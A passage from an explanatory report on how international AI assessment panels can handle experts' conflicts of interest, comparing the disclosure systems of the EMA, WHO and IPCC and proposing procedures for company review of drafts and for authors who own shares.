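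Kahl raises similar questions about Britain. In 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract with Mila, awarded without competition, to support the *International AI Safety Report* that Bengio chaired. The government carried out the conflict assessment that the law requires but has not published it. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a British research fund that awarded LawZero up to £697,756. A minister told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about what interests its members had declared. Kahl alleges no wrongdoing, but argues that each institution may check its own decision properly while none looks at how one person's roles interact. An assessment body can reduce this problem by asking members to disclose all their roles, including unpaid ones.

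### Three ways to handle declarations

Tucker and colleagues contrast the disclosure rules of three international bodies. The table adds what can happen after a declaration.

| Body | Who sees it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, in a searchable online database | The agency bars people with current shares in drug companies from its committees and restricts other members on particular products |
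| World Health Organization | WHO staff first, then the other experts and readers of the meeting report, who see the relevant interests | WHO lets the expert take part with the interest disclosed, or excludes them from some or all of the discussion |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Reviewers inside the IPCC, in confidence | The author resolves the conflict or leaves, though the IPCC can keep a uniquely qualified author if it publishes the conflict and its reasons |

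The medicines agency's system is the easiest for outsiders to check. Its committees' minutes list the restrictions on each member, so a journalist can compare them with the database. The WHO's system works only if staff pass on what they learn. In 2010 the medical journal BMJ reported that experts who helped write WHO guidance on flu drugs had done paid work for manufacturers, including Roche, the maker of Tamiflu, and that the WHO had not disclosed this. The IPCC's confidentiality may encourage fuller answers about family and money, but the public has to trust the people who read those answers.

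Oweke points out that governments collectively decide the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, whereas the UN's AI panel has to write its own procedures. The AI panel's members therefore have to decide what to disclose about themselves, which is a good reason to let a committee that includes outsiders decide instead.

Tucker and colleagues recommend full disclosure for each member, as at the medicines agency, and they are right for AI, where a few companies fund or employ much of the field. A public register could name each company and the type of tie, while only the committee sees exact amounts and addresses. Such registers exist for other government advisers. The *CST register of members' interests*, for Britain's Council for Science and Technology, lists a business owned by the husband of the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean. But entries can go out of date. Officials updated the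 page in March 2026 but had last reviewed her entry in July 2024. An AI start-up can go from nothing to a large valuation in that time, so members should confirm their entries before work begins on each chapter.

### What industry experts should do

Working at an AI company can give someone a conflict of interest, but it can also be the reason to invite them to work on an assessment. Company employees know things that outsiders would struggle to learn. They can recognise a test log with missing runs and name records that an academic wouldn't know to request. They may also persuade colleagues to answer a request.

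Excluding employees doesn't remove company influence. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. The council concludes that the European Commission can't "actively manage" conflicts of interest on its AI panel and should exclude experts who have them. It warns that companies could otherwise get the panel's decisions overturned in court. This happened in medicine in March 2024, when the EU's highest court annulled a refusal to approve a drug because an expert the medicines agency consulted had ties to a rival product.

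Members of the panel that advises the EU on its AI Act, who took office in 2026, can't be employees or contractors of an AI provider and must declare their own and their close family's interests. This rule would exclude the UN panel's members from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The stricter rule suits a body that can trigger action against a company. A scientific report binds nobody, so its authors can accept more risk from conflicts of interest in exchange for expertise, but their credibility still depends on impartial judgement.

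As a compromise, Morse and colleagues proposed that the UN keep people with current ties to industry off the committee that writes the main report, but allow up to three in each working group of 15 to 20. Former employees could serve on either. This is too lenient for people who left recently and still own shares.

It is sensible to let industry experts explain evidence and have others judge it. For example, Barral could tell the writers how Google DeepMind runs a test, but should not rate its results or those of OpenAI. She should not rate Anthropic's results either, because Google's parent company has invested in Anthropic. Industry members could still do plenty on subjects such as education or health care, provided the chapter doesn't assess their employer's products.

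### Company review of drafts

A company should check the passages that use its data, because it may be the only reader who can spot certain mistakes. But the same round of comments gives it a chance to soften the conclusions. The body can sort comments by what they would change:

| Comment from Alder | What it would change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "You tested version 4.1, not 4.0." | A fact | Correct it if the records agree |
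| "A later test scored 97%." | The evidence | Ask for every test since the submission, and apply the usual checks |
| "Say 'rarely fails', not 'fails in about 7% of cases'." | The finding | Keep the figure, let the authors decide on the wording, and publish their reply |
| "Delete this, it helps our rivals." | What readers may see | Apply the redaction clause and mark any gap |

Even factual corrections can bias a report. Suppose a draft contains 20 errors about a company, ten that flatter it and ten that harm it. The company reports nine of the harmful errors and none of the flattering ones. Each correction makes the draft more accurate, but ten of the 11 remaining errors favour the company. The assessment body can ask the company to confirm in writing that it has reported errors in its favour as well as those that harm it, and should have someone without ties to the company check the same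 passages.

A former Alder employee should not decide which of Alder's comments to accept, because that tie could bias the decision. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) examine governments' comments on a draft IPCC summary and argue that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias such reports. The body should also publish all company comments with the authors' replies, as the IPCC does with its reviewers' comments.

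If a company still disagrees, the report can include its objection. Morse and colleagues would let an industry council add footnotes, but only if its members agreed unanimously. A footnote tells readers about the dispute without changing the finding. But requiring unanimity might silence a small company that has a good point against its rivals, so a short signed statement from the objecting company seems better.

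### An author who owns shares

Suppose an author of the chapter on misuse owns $40,000 of Alder's shares, and the chapter uses Alder's refusal rate. The committee on interests could proceed as follows:

1. The author declares the holding and stops work on the chapter until the committee decides. Committee members with ties to Alder or its competitors take no part.
2. The committee checks whether the author or a close relative owns the shares directly. It can ignore a broad index fund, since almost everyone with a pension owns some Microsoft or Alphabet. It treats shares in Birch, Alder's rival, like shares in Alder.
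3. It asks whether the author has seen any of Alder's unpublished data. If not, the author may sell the shares and return to the chapter.
4. If the author has seen such data, selling could break the promise not to trade and might be illegal. The author keeps the shares and moves to a chapter that doesn't assess Alder or its competitors.
5. If the author has already drafted the passage, a colleague without ties goes back to the records and decides again whether to admit the figure, how to rate it and how to word it. The colleague doesn't read the first draft until this is done.
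6. If nobody else understands the subject well enough, the author may answer the colleague's written questions, and the body publishes the questions and answers.
7. The body records the outcome in the public register and in the chapter itself.

For an author who had to move, the note in the chapter might read:

A researcher who helped write an early draft of this chapter owns shares in Alder. She stopped working on it on 3 March. A colleague with no ties to AI companies reassessed all of Alder's data from the original records and lowered the confidence rating for the refusal rate from moderate to low.
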